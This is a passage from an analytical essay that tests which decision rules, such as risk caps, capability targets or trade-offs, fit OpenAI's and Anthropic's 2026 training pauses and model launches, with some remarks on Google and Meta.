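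Amodei wants every developer to learn from other companies' failures and to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. If developers did this, Deb and Renou's test for people with shared information would apply, and OpenAI and Anthropic would fail it.

| | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training | Had resumed training; released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Anthropic | Said that no pause was required | Delayed pretraining; held general releases |

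If both companies had fixed risk thresholds and shared one estimate of risk, that estimate would have had to fall to explain OpenAI's choices and rise to explain Anthropic's. It can't have done both, so at least one of these assumptions is wrong. The shared estimate is the most doubtful, because only OpenAI had the early test results for Astra and only Anthropic knew in detail how weak its own security was in the autumn. The companies were also judging different models, and the labels "go" and "hold" are rough, since Anthropic paused some training in August and released Fable 5.2 in November. The pattern rules out a simple account in which both companies had the same information and differed only in how much risk they accepted, but it does not show that either company was incoherent.

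### Launches in quick succession

A developer that wants to stay level with its rivals should respond to their launches. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It began releasing GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 and two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. In its announcement, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost.

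The timing is suggestive but could be coincidence. Anthropic released models on 1 September, 22 September and 9 November. Of the 78 days from 1 September to 17 November, 27 fell on one of those dates or within the next eight days. Two OpenAI launches on random dates would both have landed in those windows about 12% of the time. Even if OpenAI did choose its dates with Anthropic in mind, it could have moved the launch of a finished model by a week without accepting any more risk. Skipping a safety test to launch that week would have meant accepting more risk, but neither company has reported doing so in these cases.

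Some of OpenAI's choices went against the competitive incentive. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within a week of the Opus 5.5 launch and kept its older flagship while Google released most of its Gemini 4 models. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to persuade investors that they were growing quickly and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers while preparing for its own listing. That month it also said it would push for global standards on when development should slow or stop, which would limit its rivals as much as itself.

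### Explanations the decisions count against

The record counts most clearly against a rigid capability target. A company that had to reach a given capability by a fixed date, whatever the risk, would not have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra or kept Mythos from the public for four months. A looser target remains possible, because OpenAI's two training stops lasted only 25 days in total and Anthropic's delay may last six weeks. The evidence against a target for capability inside the company is weaker still. The models that insiders described to Axios in November had kept improving while their developers held back releases, so a company could meet such a target and still appear cautious to its customers.

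Anthropic's decisions fit a cap on total risk poorly. Amodei said in September that the danger from the whole industry was growing fast, and the company released Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 afterwards. Anthropic could still have such a cap if the cap is above the company's present estimate of r, and Amodei's promise to stop if safe AI proved impossible implies that some limit exists. But Anthropic's public argument that it should not stop alone while others continue fits a cap on added risk or a trade-off rule better.

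No pair of decisions clearly shows incoherence. The nearest candidate is OpenAI's choice to hold GPT-6.1 Astra and release GPT-6.2 Astra, but the later model was more useful and had stronger safeguards, so the two decisions don't contradict each other. The lack of a clear contradiction is only weak evidence of coherence. Even if an analyst could rank all seven OpenAI decisions by risk and benefit, a company that decided each one by coin toss would avoid any contradiction about 20% of the time. Few of the seven can be ranked against each other, which makes the test weaker still.

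A cap on added risk and a trade-off rule are the hardest to tell apart, because they differ only in how a developer responds to a larger potential gain. Anthropic's listing raised $81 billion on 19 November, and 11 days later the company announced that it was holding models back. This is a poor test of how Anthropic responds to a larger gain, because it had decided on the pretraining delay before the listing, and METR's finding arrived at about the same time. The money raised also does not make the next model more profitable, and may even have made waiting easier.

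Google's and Meta's public records are too short to test. Each company has one disclosed set of hacks and a few launches, and Meta has one announced delay. Without knowing how dangerous each company thought its models were, an outsider can make any of the explanations fit these records.
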